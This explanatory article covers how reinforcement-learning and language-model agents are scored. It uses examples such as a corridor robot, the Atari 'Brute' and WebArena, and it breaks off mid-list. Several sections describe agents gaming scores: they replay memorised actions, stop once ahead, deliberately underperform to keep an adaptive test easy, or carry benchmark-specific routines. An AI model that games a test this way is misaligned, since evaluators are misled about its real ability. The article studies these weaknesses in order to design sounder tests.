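# Testing agents across environments, metrics and timescales

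## What an agent's score measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. The program tries an action, receives a number rating the outcome, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that brought higher numbers. Researchers have trained such programs to play video games and steer stratospheric balloons. To test a program, they run it in one or more environments, usually simulated, and summarise the results as a score. Most claims of progress in the field are based on these scores.

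An agent can earn a high score without having the ability the test was meant to measure. It may have been lucky, the scoring formula may give credit for the wrong thing, or a fixed feature of the test environment may make the ability unnecessary. Researchers look for such cases by varying the test conditions. The same problems arise with agents built on large language models, which carry out multi-step tasks such as programming.

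### A robot in a corridor

In a hypothetical test, a robot starts at cell 5 of a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. One end has a charging dock with a lamp above it, visible to the robot's camera. At every step the robot moves one cell left or right, but if it drives into the wall at the end without a dock, it stays where it is. It receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the dock and 0 on every other step. The designer wants to know whether the robot can use the lamp to find the dock.

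The robot's control program is the agent, a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose them, such as "move towards the lamp". The environment is the corridor with its dock and lamp, plus the rules for movement and reward. An episode is one attempt, which runs from the start until the robot reaches the dock or a time limit.

*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) gives the usual formal description of an environment as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action. In the corridor, a state is the robot's cell and the end where the dock is.

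The return adds up the rewards of an episode, usually with a discount on later ones:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_T$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps in the episode and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Since every reward in the corridor except the last is zero, the return is $\gamma^{T-1}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that drives straight to the dock in 5 steps has a return of 0.96, and one that takes 80 steps has a return of 0.45. With $\gamma = 1$, both have a return of 1.

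Chance affects a run through the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. The seed determines the agent's initial settings, the actions it tries while exploring, and any random events in the environment. Researchers can reproduce a run's history by reusing its seed, but a different seed can lead to a very different history.

### Judging an algorithm and judging a policy

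A score may describe a learning algorithm, the procedure that turns experience into a policy, or one policy that the algorithm produced. To judge the algorithm, a researcher trains it from scratch many times with different seeds. Each complete training is a run. To judge a policy, the researcher stops the learning and records many attempts by that policy, each of which is a rollout. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) separately quantifies how much runs differ from one another during training and how much the rollouts of a fixed policy differ after it.

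Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare an algorithm to a subspecies of rat and each agent it produces to a single animal. Testing one agent is not enough to describe the algorithm, just as watching one rat in a maze is not enough to describe the subspecies. In an experiment in *Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2023), one algorithm run on one small grid world produced a policy that more often reached the goal on the left and another that more often reached the goal on the right. A thousand rollouts of one policy would measure its behavior precisely but would not show how the other behaves.

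An average over runs has the opposite weakness, because it may not describe any actual agent. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents on Mountain Car with DQN, an algorithm that combines reinforcement learning with a deep neural network. In this task, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and the agent loses 1 point per step. The mean return was about −425. The most likely result for any one agent was about −450, while some agents reached −250. The mean is little help to someone who will install a single trained controller and needs to know which kind of agent they have.

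The meaning of a score also depends on whether it includes the learning period. Online returns are the rewards an agent collects while it learns, so every exploratory mistake lowers them. For offline returns, the researcher pauses learning at intervals and tests the current policy, so exploration during learning doesn't lower the score. Patterson and colleagues point out that the two learning curves can look alike even though they measure different things. Online returns suit a robot that learns on the job in a busy building, while offline returns suit one that learns in a simulator before anyone depends on it.

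### Four choices behind a score

In the simplest experiment that Patterson and colleagues describe, an agent learns to cross a maze. It receives a reward of 1 at the goal, with a discount factor of 0.99, and trains for 30,000 steps. At each step they plot the return of the current episode, then they average the curve to get a single score, which is 0.827 for the run they show. The best possible return is about 0.86, from a path of 15 steps. Even in this simple experiment, the score depends on the choice of maze, the decision to average discounted returns over steps, the length of training, and the one run they plotted. They then plot 30 agents to check whether that run was lucky.

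Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, write the general case as a formula. The overall score of algorithm $i$ is

$$y_i = \sum_j q_j \, \mathbf{E}\left[g(X_{i,j}, j)\right]$$

where $X_{i,j}$ is the result of one run of the algorithm in environment $j$. It is a random quantity, because it depends on the seed. The function $g$ puts results from different environments on a common scale, and the weights $q_j$, which sum to 1, determine how much each environment counts. Nobody can observe the expectation $\mathbf{E}$ directly, so researchers estimate it from the runs they have.

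A score is therefore an estimate that depends on four choices:

- the environments and their weights;
- the payoff function, which turns a sequence of rewards into one number, for instance a sum, an average or a discounted sum;
- the length of training and observation;
- the runs that enter the average (or, for a single policy, the rollouts).

A degenerate strategy is one that scores well without the skill the test is supposed to measure. In the corridor, one bad choice out of the four is enough for such a strategy to score well.

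**Environments.** Suppose the dock always stands at the right-hand end. A robot that always moves right then scores 0.96, the maximum at $\gamma = 0.99$, even with its camera covered. If the dock is equally likely to stand at either end, the same robot fails in half the episodes and its average drops to 0.48. The choice of environments also affects comparisons between learning algorithms. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, a later algorithm that builds on it, on several subsets of the Atari games, a widely used collection of around 60 console games. Their ranking can change with the subset. Versions of the same game can also differ. By default, two common software libraries end an episode when the player loses a life, while two others continue, and this setting alone had a large effect on DQN's performance in Castro's tests.

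**Payoff function.** With $\gamma = 1$ and 1,000 steps per episode, a robot that moves at random scores 1, the same as a robot that follows the lamp, because it reaches the dock in practically every episode, even though it needs 80 steps on average. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the random robot scores 0.57 and the lamp-following robot scores 0.96. Patterson and colleagues list using $\gamma = 1$ among the common errors in the field, because it gives an episode of 10 steps the same return as one of 10,000. In work on Atari, most agents learn to maximise a discounted return, but researchers then report an undiscounted one. Castro does not object to this practice, but he recommends that papers state both discount factors.

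**Length of training and observation.** If the caretaker moves the dock to the other end after every hundred episodes, the robot that always moves right scores 0.96 when the test stops after fifty episodes with the dock on the right, and 0.48 when it goes on to two hundred. A short experiment measures early learning, while only a very long one can show whether an agent keeps a good policy once it has found it. The result can also depend on whether length is counted in episodes or steps. Patterson and colleagues describe one agent that spends 9,999 steps exploring in its first episode and another that happens on the goal after 100. The explorer appears to learn much faster from then on when length is counted in episodes, but there may be little difference when it is counted in steps.

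**Runs.** A learning algorithm could pick a direction at random when training starts and never change it. With the dock fixed on the right, half its runs end in a perfect policy and half in a useless one. A researcher who trains it five times and reports the best run has a 97% chance of reporting a perfect score.

Tuning can hide the same kind of selection. Researchers usually try many values for an algorithm's hyperparameters (the settings a person fixes before training, such as the size of each learning step) and report results only for the best ones. Jordan and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every parameter of the policy counts as a hyperparameter. Tuning could then find the optimal policy, and the algorithm would look optimal without having learned anything. They propose that an algorithm's definition should include how it sets its own hyperparameters, so that an algorithm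 that works only after heavy tuning gets a lower score.

### Three sources of an undeserved score

An agent can get an undeserved score through luck in a small sample, a defect in the scoring, or a regularity in the environment that it exploits.

Luck is the most familiar of these and is easy to underestimate. Patterson and colleagues describe ten runs of DQN on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task. About 5% of DQN runs on this task end very badly, but none of these ten did, which has about a 60% chance of happening. Their average was therefore too high, and four of the confidence intervals computed from them missed the true mean, which Patterson and colleagues had estimated from 250 runs. DQN also seemed more reliable than it is, because the sample included none of the rare failures. More runs reduce this problem, and in this case about 30 were enough for an accurate average.

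More runs cannot fix a defect in the scoring. The random robot with $\gamma = 1$ scores 1 after ten episodes and after ten million. Sometimes the defect is the use of an average. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, imagine two breakfast-cooking robots with the same expected return. One makes a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the other 15%, while the other makes a decent breakfast every day. Most people would choose the second robot. Patterson and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where very good treatment for some patients can offset very poor treatment for others in the average, and about helicopter landing, where a trained agent should never crash. For such uses they suggest reporting the worst case or counting how often performance falls below an acceptable level.

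Flageat and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty for inconsistency:

$$\text{score} = P - \alpha\sigma$$

In this formula $P$ is the average return, $\sigma$ is the spread of returns across rollouts, and the user sets $\alpha$ according to how much consistency matters. The score depends heavily on how the spread is measured. Flageat and colleagues prefer the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a result from the median, because a few freak results barely affect it. But if a superb breakfast scores 100 points and a burned one 0, the median is 100 and more than half the mornings score exactly that. The median absolute deviation is then zero, so the robot that burns the eggs receives no penalty whatever the value of $\alpha$. The standard deviation, which they also report as an alternative, is about 36. Chan and colleagues use a robust measure of spread too, but they note that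 it cuts off the tails of the distribution. They therefore add a separate measure of risk, the conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst outcomes up to a chosen fraction. For the worst 15% of mornings, that average is zero points.

A regularity in the environment can make a score misleading even when the formula is sound and the sample is large. The original Atari console is deterministic, so the same button presses from the same start always lead to the same game. An agent can in principle succeed by replaying a fixed sequence of presses without using the screen, just as the robot can always move right. The remedy is to change the environment. Castro describes two such changes for Atari, a random number of idle steps before play begins and "sticky actions", which make the console repeat the previous action with some probability. Later tests apply the same idea to agents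 that have learned shortcuts, which are features that predict reward only in the training environment.

Each remedy addresses a different problem. Running another thousand episodes in the same corridor only makes the researcher more certain that the robot that always moves right scores 0.96. Moving the dock exposes that robot's reliance on a fixed location but doesn't affect the random robot, which reaches the dock at either end. Whether a regularity in the environment makes a score undeserved also depends on what the researcher claims the score shows. If the robot will work in one building where the dock never moves, "always move right" is a good policy, and the score is misleading only as evidence that the robot can find docks.

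The sources overlap in practice. Early versions of Mountain Car let an episode run until the car escaped, which could take thousands of steps at first. A later version ends the episode after 200 steps. Because the car loses 1 point per step, its return can't fall below −200, so the scores understate how badly it does in the worst episodes. The cutoff also puts a stuck car back at the start, which makes the task easier to learn. Patterson and colleagues tested one algorithm with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps and found that the shorter limits raised its average performance and hid much of the variation between runs. They recommend a limit of at least 10,000 steps for this task.

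## Scores that reward speed, luck and stopping early

The robot in the corridor moves one cell per step, so its score depends on the number of steps, not on elapsed time. Real agents differ in speed, and a program may act thousands of times in the second a person needs for one decision. An agent can also hurry, wait or stop as part of its policy. Hernández-Orallo (2010), in *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time*, looks for a payoff function that stays fair when every agent gets the same amount of time and sets its own pace.

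In his setting, the test can end at any moment, and the agent does not know when. The environment responds to every action immediately. A longer test should give a more reliable score, and an agent that acts at random at a steady rate should have the same expected score regardless of its speed or the test's length. He rejects giving every agent the same number of actions, because a test of an unknown agent could then take milliseconds or years. He also rejects giving each action a fixed time slot, because fast agents would spend most of the test waiting.

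### Three ways to combine rewards

Suppose an agent takes $n$ actions in a test of $T$ seconds and receives the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$. (In the corridor $T$ counted steps, but here it is clock time.) The three usual payoff functions are

$$\text{total} = \mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\right] \qquad \text{average} = \mathbf{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\right] \qquad \text{discounted} = \mathbf{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma_i r_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma_i}\right]$$

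The weights $\gamma_i$ normally shrink from each action to the next, for instance by 1% each time.

Total reward can favour fast robots over accurate ones. Suppose a robot faces three buttons and two cells, and a ball alternates between the cells. Button 1 gives a reward of 0.1 when the ball is in the first cell, button 2 gives 0.1 when it is in the second, and every other press gives nothing. One robot always presses button 1, three times a second. In 30 seconds it makes 90 presses, half of which are rewarded, and scores 4.5. Another robot presses buttons at random ten times a second. Only a third of its 300 presses are rewarded, but it scores 10. A robot that watched the ball and pressed the right button once a second would never make a mistake, but it would score 3, the lowest total of the three.

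Dividing the totals by the 30 seconds leaves the order unchanged. Dividing them by the number of presses puts the robots in a sensible order, with 0.1 for the robot that watches the ball, 0.05 for the one that always presses button 1 and 0.033 for the random one. But this average doesn't depend on speed, so a robot that pressed button 1 once an hour would also score 0.05.

One might hope for a compromise. Hernández-Orallo tries multiplying accuracy by $\sqrt{n}/T$ for students in a half-hour exam who receive one exercise after another. Several of the values he prints do not follow from this formula, which gives the following scores when $T$ is in hours:

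| Student | Exercises done | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 15 | 10 | 5.16 |
| Quick | 42 | 18 | 5.55 |
| Careful | 5 | 4 | 3.58 |
| Fast guesser | 5,000 | 50 | 1.41 |
| Very fast guesser | 4,000,000 | 4,000 | 4.00 |

He reports that the very fast guesser ranks first. With the corrected values it ranks third, still ahead of the careful student, who made one mistake. His broader point still holds, that a fast enough guesser can always win if the credit for speed has no ceiling. If the same guesser did 16 million exercises with the same accuracy of one in a thousand, it would score 8 and beat everyone. The formula also gives lower scores for longer exams. If the steady student kept up the same pace and accuracy for two hours, the score would drop from 5.16 to 2.58.

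The same difficulty arises with other resources. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, distinguishes the score achieved at a given level of spending from the spending needed to reach a given score (METR, 2026).

Discounting has a different weakness: it puts most of the weight on the start of the test. If weights shrink by 1% per action, the first 500 actions carry 99.3% of the weight in a long test. An agent that acts ten times a second takes those 500 actions in 50 seconds, so the remaining 29 minutes of a half-hour test hardly affect its score. If it guesses correctly by luck in the first minute and fails afterwards, it beats an equally fast agent that spends the first minute learning and then makes no mistakes. An agent that acts once every ten seconds takes only 180 actions in the half hour, so under the same weights its score reflects most of the test.

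Building the discount into the environment still gives early actions too much weight. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of machine intelligence requires that an agent's total reward in any environment be at most 1. One way to satisfy this is to halve the available reward after every action, but then the first ten rewards make up 99.9% of the total an agent could ever get. Hernández-Orallo accepts discounting inside a learning algorithm, where it helps the agent choose actions, but objects to using it to score the agent, because an agent usually spends its first actions exploring.

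### Making random action worth zero

The random robot earns points in the button test because no press can lose it points, so more presses can only raise its total. Hernández-Orallo therefore uses balanced environments, in which all rewards lie between −1 and +1, and an agent that acts at random at any steady rate has an expected total of zero at every moment of the test.

The button test becomes balanced if the right button scores +1 and each of the two wrong ones scores −0.5. Random presses then average $\frac{1}{3} \times 1 - \frac{2}{3} \times 0.5 = 0$ at any speed. The robot that always presses button 1 averages 0.25 per press, and the robot that watches the ball averages 1. In 30 seconds their totals are 22.5 and 30, so the better robot now scores higher even though it presses more slowly.

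Balancing removes the advantage of speed only for agents that act at random. A robot that found the right button on 34% of its presses would average 0.01 per press, barely better than chance, but at 10,000 presses a second it would total 3,000 after 30 seconds. This is a reason to average scores over actions as well as balance the environment.

A positive score doesn't always reflect skill, even in a balanced environment. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, describe a test with three buttons and three cells, in which pressing the button under a white ball gives a reward of +1 and pressing the one under a black ball gives −1. The white ball appears in the first cell half the time and in each of the others a quarter of the time. Random pressing averages zero, but always pressing the first button averages 0.5 without looking at the cells, and always pressing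 the second or the third averages −0.25. A robot that happens to always press the first button therefore gets an undeserved score, as does the robot that always moves right in the corridor.

Some environments are balanced by their symmetry. In another of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's examples, the agent moves on a grid of 81 cells with two objects called Good and Evil. Being near Good raises the reward, and being near Evil lowers it by the same rule, so an agent that moves at random gains as much as it loses on average. For existing games, which rarely have this symmetry, they suggest running random agents many times and shifting the scores so that those agents average zero.

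### Stopping while ahead

Averaging over actions in a balanced environment deals with both random and mediocre fast agents, but an agent can still raise its score by stopping at the right time. In one of Hernández-Orallo's examples, a student answers exercises at random, rushing on after each wrong answer and stopping at the first right one. Similarly, an agent in a balanced environment can act at random until its average is positive and then do nothing for the rest of the test.

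The agent's gain is easy to calculate when every action brings +1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent stops the first time its total reaches +1. This can only happen after an odd number of actions, $2k+1$, of which $k+1$ brought a gain and $k$ a loss. The number of sequences that first reach +1 at that point is the Catalan number $C_k = \binom{2k}{k}/(k+1)$, and each sequence has probability $1/2^{2k+1}$. Half of all agents therefore stop after one action with an average of 1, an eighth stop after three with an average of 1/3, and a sixteenth stop after five with an average of 1/5.

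Propp (2026), in *Estimating π with a Coin*, adds up the whole series. He works with the share of heads, which here is the share of actions that bring +1:

$$\mathbf{E}[\text{share}] = \sum_{k \ge 0} \frac{C_k}{2^{2k+1}} \cdot \frac{k+1}{2k+1} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{k \ge 0} \frac{1}{4^k} \binom{2k}{k} \frac{1}{2k+1} = \frac{1}{2}\arcsin(1) = \frac{\pi}{4}$$

The last sum is the power series of the arcsine at 1. An average of gains and losses is twice the share of gains minus 1, so the agent's expected average is

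$$2 \cdot \frac{\pi}{4} - 1 = \frac{\pi}{2} - 1 \approx 0.571$$

An agent that kept acting to the end would have to gain on 79% of its actions to get the same score. Stopping early gives an even higher score if the agent has a little skill. *Estimating Many Constants With a Coin* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2026) covers biased coins and larger leads. Summing the series gives an average of about 0.68 for an agent that gains on 60% of its actions and stops at its first lead. Without stopping early, that agent would average 0.2, and one that gains on 80% of its actions would average only 0.6.

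The trick also works in short tests. After 100 actions, about 92% of the random agents have been ahead at some point and stopped. The other 8% are still losing, by about 12 points on average, but this is only roughly −0.12 per action. The expected average per action across all the agents is 0.56, almost the same as in an unlimited test. Their expected total is zero, because the large losses of the 8% cancel the single points won by the rest. In this example the agents score well because the average gives an early win its full value and spreads a late loss over many actions.

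Stopping at the first lead is close to the best an agent can do. Mathematicians call the search for the best rule the Chow-Robbins game, in which a player tosses a coin, stops at any time and receives the share of heads as the payoff. The value of a position is the larger of the current share and the average value of the two positions that the next toss could produce. The game has no last toss, so there is no natural place to start calculating backwards. *Rigorous computer analysis of the Chow-Robbins game* (Häggström and Wästlund, 2012) starts from a horizon of 10 million tosses. Beyond that horizon, it uses a lower bound, the share a player can always secure, and an upper bound, based on what a player could get by foreseeing every later toss. Working back from both, it finds that the best rule has an expected share of about 0.79295.

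*On the Sn/n-Problem* (Christensen and Fischer, 2019) uses tighter bounds and states the result directly for gains and losses of 1: the best stopping rule has an expected average of 0.585907. An agent that stops as soon as its average is positive has an expected average of 0.571. Hernández-Orallo gives 0.58 for this agent in a footnote, but that is the value for the best rule.

The best rule differs in that the player sometimes waits for a larger lead. Häggström and Wästlund show that a player should stop after a first toss of heads but continue with two heads and one tail. A lead of two is enough to stop with five heads and three tails, but not with six and four, and after 100 tosses the player should stop only with a lead of at least eight. These refinements add just 0.015 to the expected average. Always waiting for a lead of two lowers it by much more. Propp gives an expected share of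 $\ln 2$ for that rule, which means an average of only 0.386.

### An average that fades when the agent stops

Hernández-Orallo's repair is to average only the first $n^*$ rewards, where

$$n^* = \left\lfloor n \times \frac{t}{T} \right\rfloor$$

Here $t$ is the time of the agent's last action, and the brackets mean rounding down. While an agent keeps acting, $t$ stays close to $T$ and nearly all its rewards count. Once it stops, $t$ stays fixed while $T$ grows, and the formula drops its rewards one by one, starting with the most recent.

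Suppose a random agent acts once a second, receives −1, +1, −1, +1 and +1, and stops after five seconds because its total is now +1. Its ordinary average is 0.2 from then on. The repaired average depends on when the examiner ends the test:

| End of test $T$ | $n \times t / T$ | $n^*$ | Repaired average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 6 seconds | 4.17 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 seconds | 3.13 | 3 | −0.33 |
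| 10 seconds | 2.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 seconds | 1.25 | 1 | −1 |
| 26 seconds | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

The first-lead rule now fails completely. The agent's total was never positive before its last action, so its score cannot be above zero once the formula drops that action. The table also shows that the repair can make scores very unstable for agents that act rarely. At 20 seconds, the whole score depends on a single reward.

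Hernández-Orallo supports the repair with theorems, whose proofs appear in an extended version of the paper. He first shows that the ordinary average needs repairing, since in some balanced environments a random agent with a stopping rule keeps a positive expected average however long the test goes on. With the repaired average, an agent that eventually stops for good cannot keep a positive score in the limit of a very long test, because once it stops, $n$ and $t$ are fixed and $n^*$ falls to zero. A random agent that acts at a steady rate also ends up at zero in every balanced environment, with or without a stopping rule.

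These guarantees hold in the limit, but a real test ends earlier. They also apply to good agents, so if a robot solves its task perfectly and then switches itself off, its score will fall to zero over time. The formula therefore suits environments that offer endless rewards. In the corridor, the episode ends when the robot reaches the dock. If the clock kept running after that, the formula would penalise the behaviour the designer wants.

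An agent can still gain by pausing, even if it never stops for good. Suppose a random agent acts after 1, 2, 4 and 12 seconds. It wins a point on its first action and loses one on each of the other three, so its ordinary average is −0.5. If the test ends at 30 seconds, then $n^* = \lfloor 4 \times 12 / 30 \rfloor = 1$, so only the first reward counts and the repaired average is +1. The result is the same if the test ends at any time after 24 seconds and up to 48. If the agent acts again at 48 seconds and then waits even longer, eventually only its first reward will count again. After an initial loss, an agent would do better to act quickly and steadily, so that the loss becomes a small part of the average. Neither guarantee covers an agent that varies its pace this way, because it neither stops for good nor always acts at a steady rate.

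Hernández-Orallo acknowledges this gap. He shows that an agent gains by waiting exactly when its current score is higher than its expected score after the next action, and that no timing policy is best in every balanced environment. He concludes that examiners must accept timing as part of an agent's behaviour, and adds that good timing can help tell good agents from bad ones. But the lack of a universally best policy is a weak safeguard, because a policy can raise an agent's score in many environments without being best in all of them.

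His paper compares the payoff functions on twelve questions. The main ones are:

| Property | Total, any environment | Total, balanced | Average, balanced | Discounted, balanced | Repaired average, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random agents score the same at any speed and test length | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A fast mediocre agent cannot score well | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A better but slower agent beats a worse but faster one | No | No | Yes | Depends on the weights | Yes |
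| Early actions matter no more than later ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Works when decisions take longer and longer | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Resists stopping policies | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Resists other uses of timing | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The repaired average gets a yes on eleven of the twelve questions. These verdicts are its inventor's and rest on argument rather than experiment, and some need qualification. The plain total resists early stopping in the first column only because rewards there are never negative, so an agent that stops just loses further reward. In a balanced environment, the total gets a no. The coin example supports that verdict for an unlimited test, where almost every agent eventually reaches +1 and stops. Within any fixed number of actions, however, the expected total is zero.

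Hernández-Orallo notes that the repaired average only mildly penalises an agent whose decision times grow moderately. But if each decision takes longer than all the previous ones together, fewer than half of the agent's rewards count just before its next action. A cruder method that answers sooner may then score higher.

### The anytime intelligence test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe developed these ideas for a test that could measure the intelligence of any person, animal or machine and give a usable estimate whenever the examiner stops it. They started from Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which adds up an agent's expected total reward over all computable environments, weighting each by $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. No procedure can compute $K$ in general, and the sum runs over infinitely many environments and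 actions. The weights also favour the simplest environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the roughly 16 environments with a complexity of up to 4 bits would carry about 95% of the weight.

Their anytime test replaces the infinite sum with a sample and adjusts the difficulty to the agent. All the environments are balanced. They are also reward-sensitive, which means that the agent can always still do something to change its later rewards. Complexity combines the length of an environment's program with the time the program needs to respond, so that the examiner can calculate it. The procedure is as follows:

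1. Start with a complexity of 1 and a time window of one microsecond.
2. Choose an unused environment of about the current complexity and let the agent act in it until the window closes.
3. Record the average reward, $R$, and multiply the complexity by $1 + R/2$.
4. Make the window 50% longer and return to step 2.
5. When the examiner ends the test, average the recorded rewards over all the environments used.

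A random agent has an expected score of zero at any speed. A slow but capable agent scores zero at first because each time window ends before it can act. Once the windows are long enough, it starts to earn rewards and moves on to harder environments.

Speed therefore still affects the score, even in long tests. In half an hour the test reaches its 51st environment. The first 35 have windows shorter than a second, so an agent that needs a second per action scores zero in all of them. Even with a perfect 1 in each of the other 16, its final score would be 0.31. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that speed matters less as the test gets longer, but its effect shrinks slowly because the number of environments grows with the logarithm of the time. After 24 hours the same agent could score at most 0.43. An examiner who knows roughly how fast an agent is can start with a longer window, but the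 agent's score is then hard to compare with scores from tests that started at a microsecond.

Another proposed version measures each window in actions instead of seconds. An agent that scores badly when measured in seconds but well when measured in actions is slow but capable. The test based on actions could take very long for slow agents, which are the ones that need it.

Adaptive difficulty gives agents another way to cheat. An agent could do well in an easy environment, then deliberately do slightly badly in the next one to return to the easy level. If any small failure lowered the difficulty, the agent could average about 0.5 without ever facing a hard problem. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe make the change in difficulty proportional to the reward. After a perfect reward of 1 raises the complexity by half, the agent needs a reward of −0.67 to bring it back down, which leaves an average of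 0.17 for the two environments. This is still above zero, but the agent cannot continue indefinitely, because the test never repeats an environment and automatically raises the complexity when the easy ones run out.

The two researchers and their colleagues worked on the test in a project from 2009 to 2011. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave versions of it to people and to Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, which scored competitively with the people. People can do much that Q-learning cannot, so this result counts against treating the score as a measure of general intelligence, at least with the environments used in those trials. The result doesn't show whether the repaired average works as intended. The project's list of publications, on anYnt's page *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, describes only the 2010 paper as dealing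 with stopping policies, so the case for the repair remains mathematical.

*A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) explores a measure that weights tasks by difficulty instead of using an adaptive test. A task's difficulty depends on how complex a policy must be to perform acceptably in it, so an environment with elaborate rules can count as easy if a simple policy performs acceptably there.

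*A Measure of Real-Time Intelligence* drops the assumption that the environment waits for the agent. The environment can change at any step of the agent's computation, so the measure penalizes slow thinking without a separate formula for speed. If rewards and losses also keep arriving while the agent does nothing, the agent can't protect a lucky score by stopping.

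## Trivial agents as a check on a benchmark

The robot that always moves right shows that an agent can do well in the corridor without using the lamp. Researchers can apply the same check to any benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing agents. They build a trivial agent, designed to lack the tested skill, and run it under the same rules as the serious agents. If it scores well, the benchmark rewards something other than the skill.

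Whether a trivial agent's score is high depends on how other agents score. Passing 38% of the tasks matters little if serious agents pass 95%, but it undermines the comparison if they pass 35%. The conclusion also depends on what the trivial agent lacks. If it ignores the screen, a high score is evidence that the benchmark doesn't test reactions to the screen. If it uses the screen but learns by a very simple method, a high score is only evidence that the tasks don't need a sophisticated method.

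### Replaying a memorised game

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested how far an agent can get in Atari games by replaying memorised actions. The Arcade Learning Environment is the software researchers use to run the games. The test used the Brute, an algorithm that exploits the environment's determinism. The Brute stores every history of actions and screens it has met in a tree, with the rewards along each branch. In a deterministic game it needs to try each branch only once. It works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the best path so far, then follows that path, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. It treats every history as a separate case, so it cannot apply what it learned on one screen to a similar screen reached by another route.

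Sticky actions disrupt such memorised play. With $\varsigma$ as the probability of a repeat, the console's action at step $t$ is

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

Here $a_t$ is the action the agent chooses and $A_t$ the one the console executes. Machado and colleagues set $\varsigma$ to 0.25 and compared the Brute with DQN after 50 million frames of play in each game. The scores are averages over the last 100 episodes of training:

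| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

When the games were deterministic, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders but did badly in Freeway. In an earlier comparison under a different protocol, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. With sticky actions, the Brute lost at least 62% of its score in every game, while DQN's scores changed by 11% at most. A third algorithm, which learns from hand-designed features of the screen, lost up to a fifth of its score, so sticky actions can also lower the scores of agents that respond to the screen.

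Sticky actions hurt the Brute so much because it relies on exact timing. When an agent changes its action, the console first repeats the old one exactly $k$ times with probability $\varsigma^k(1-\varsigma)$. (The printed formula swaps $\varsigma$ and $1-\varsigma$.) At $\varsigma = 0.25$, the average delay is a third of a frame, which hardly affects a player who watches the screen and reacts. But a memorised sequence with ten changes of button has only a $0.75^{10}$ chance, or about 6%, of running exactly on time, and after a late press the game can differ from the one in memory.

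Randomising the start is a weaker remedy. If each episode begins with between 0 and $k$ idle steps, there are at most $k+1$ different games to memorise, and in Freeway the idle steps have no effect at all. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones disrupts memorised sequences, but it can also badly hurt a good player. In Q\*bert, a single wrong jump can throw the player off the pyramid. With sticky actions, the player can still cancel a jump by releasing the joystick in time, because the release will probably take effect before the next landing.

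These scores are now out of date, but the remedy, sticky actions, is still in use. Machado and colleagues built it into a new version of the software, and Castro's 2025 paper covers it.

Agents built on language models can memorise too. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) points out that a lookup table could score 100% on many benchmarks for such agents. It gives a milder, real example from WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of websites. The leading agent at the time, STeP, passed 35.8% of the tasks, over ten percentage points more than the next agent, but it contained routines written for specific benchmark tasks. For instance, it opened a user's profile on the copy of Reddit by adding a fixed ending to the web address, which would fail if the site changed its addresses. This was reasonable for STeP's developers, who wanted to handle a known list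 of tasks, but the score misleads anyone choosing an agent for other websites.

Tasks the developers have never seen would expose such routines, much as sticky actions expose the Brute. Kapoor and colleagues examined 17 agent benchmarks and found that only five had suitable held-out tasks or planned to add them.

### Random search and standing still

In continuous control, an agent sets the forces in the joints of a simulated body, usually to make it walk. By 2018 researchers were training neural networks for these tasks with increasingly complicated algorithms. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, asked how much of this machinery the standard tasks required. Their policies are linear: each joint force is a weighted sum of the body's measured positions and speeds. To improve the weights $\theta$, the algorithm does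 the following:

1. Draw $N$ random directions $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_N$ in which to change the weights.
2. For each direction, run one episode with the weights moved slightly along it and another with the weights moved the opposite way, and record the rewards $r_k^+$ and $r_k^-$.
3. Shift the weights towards the directions that did better:

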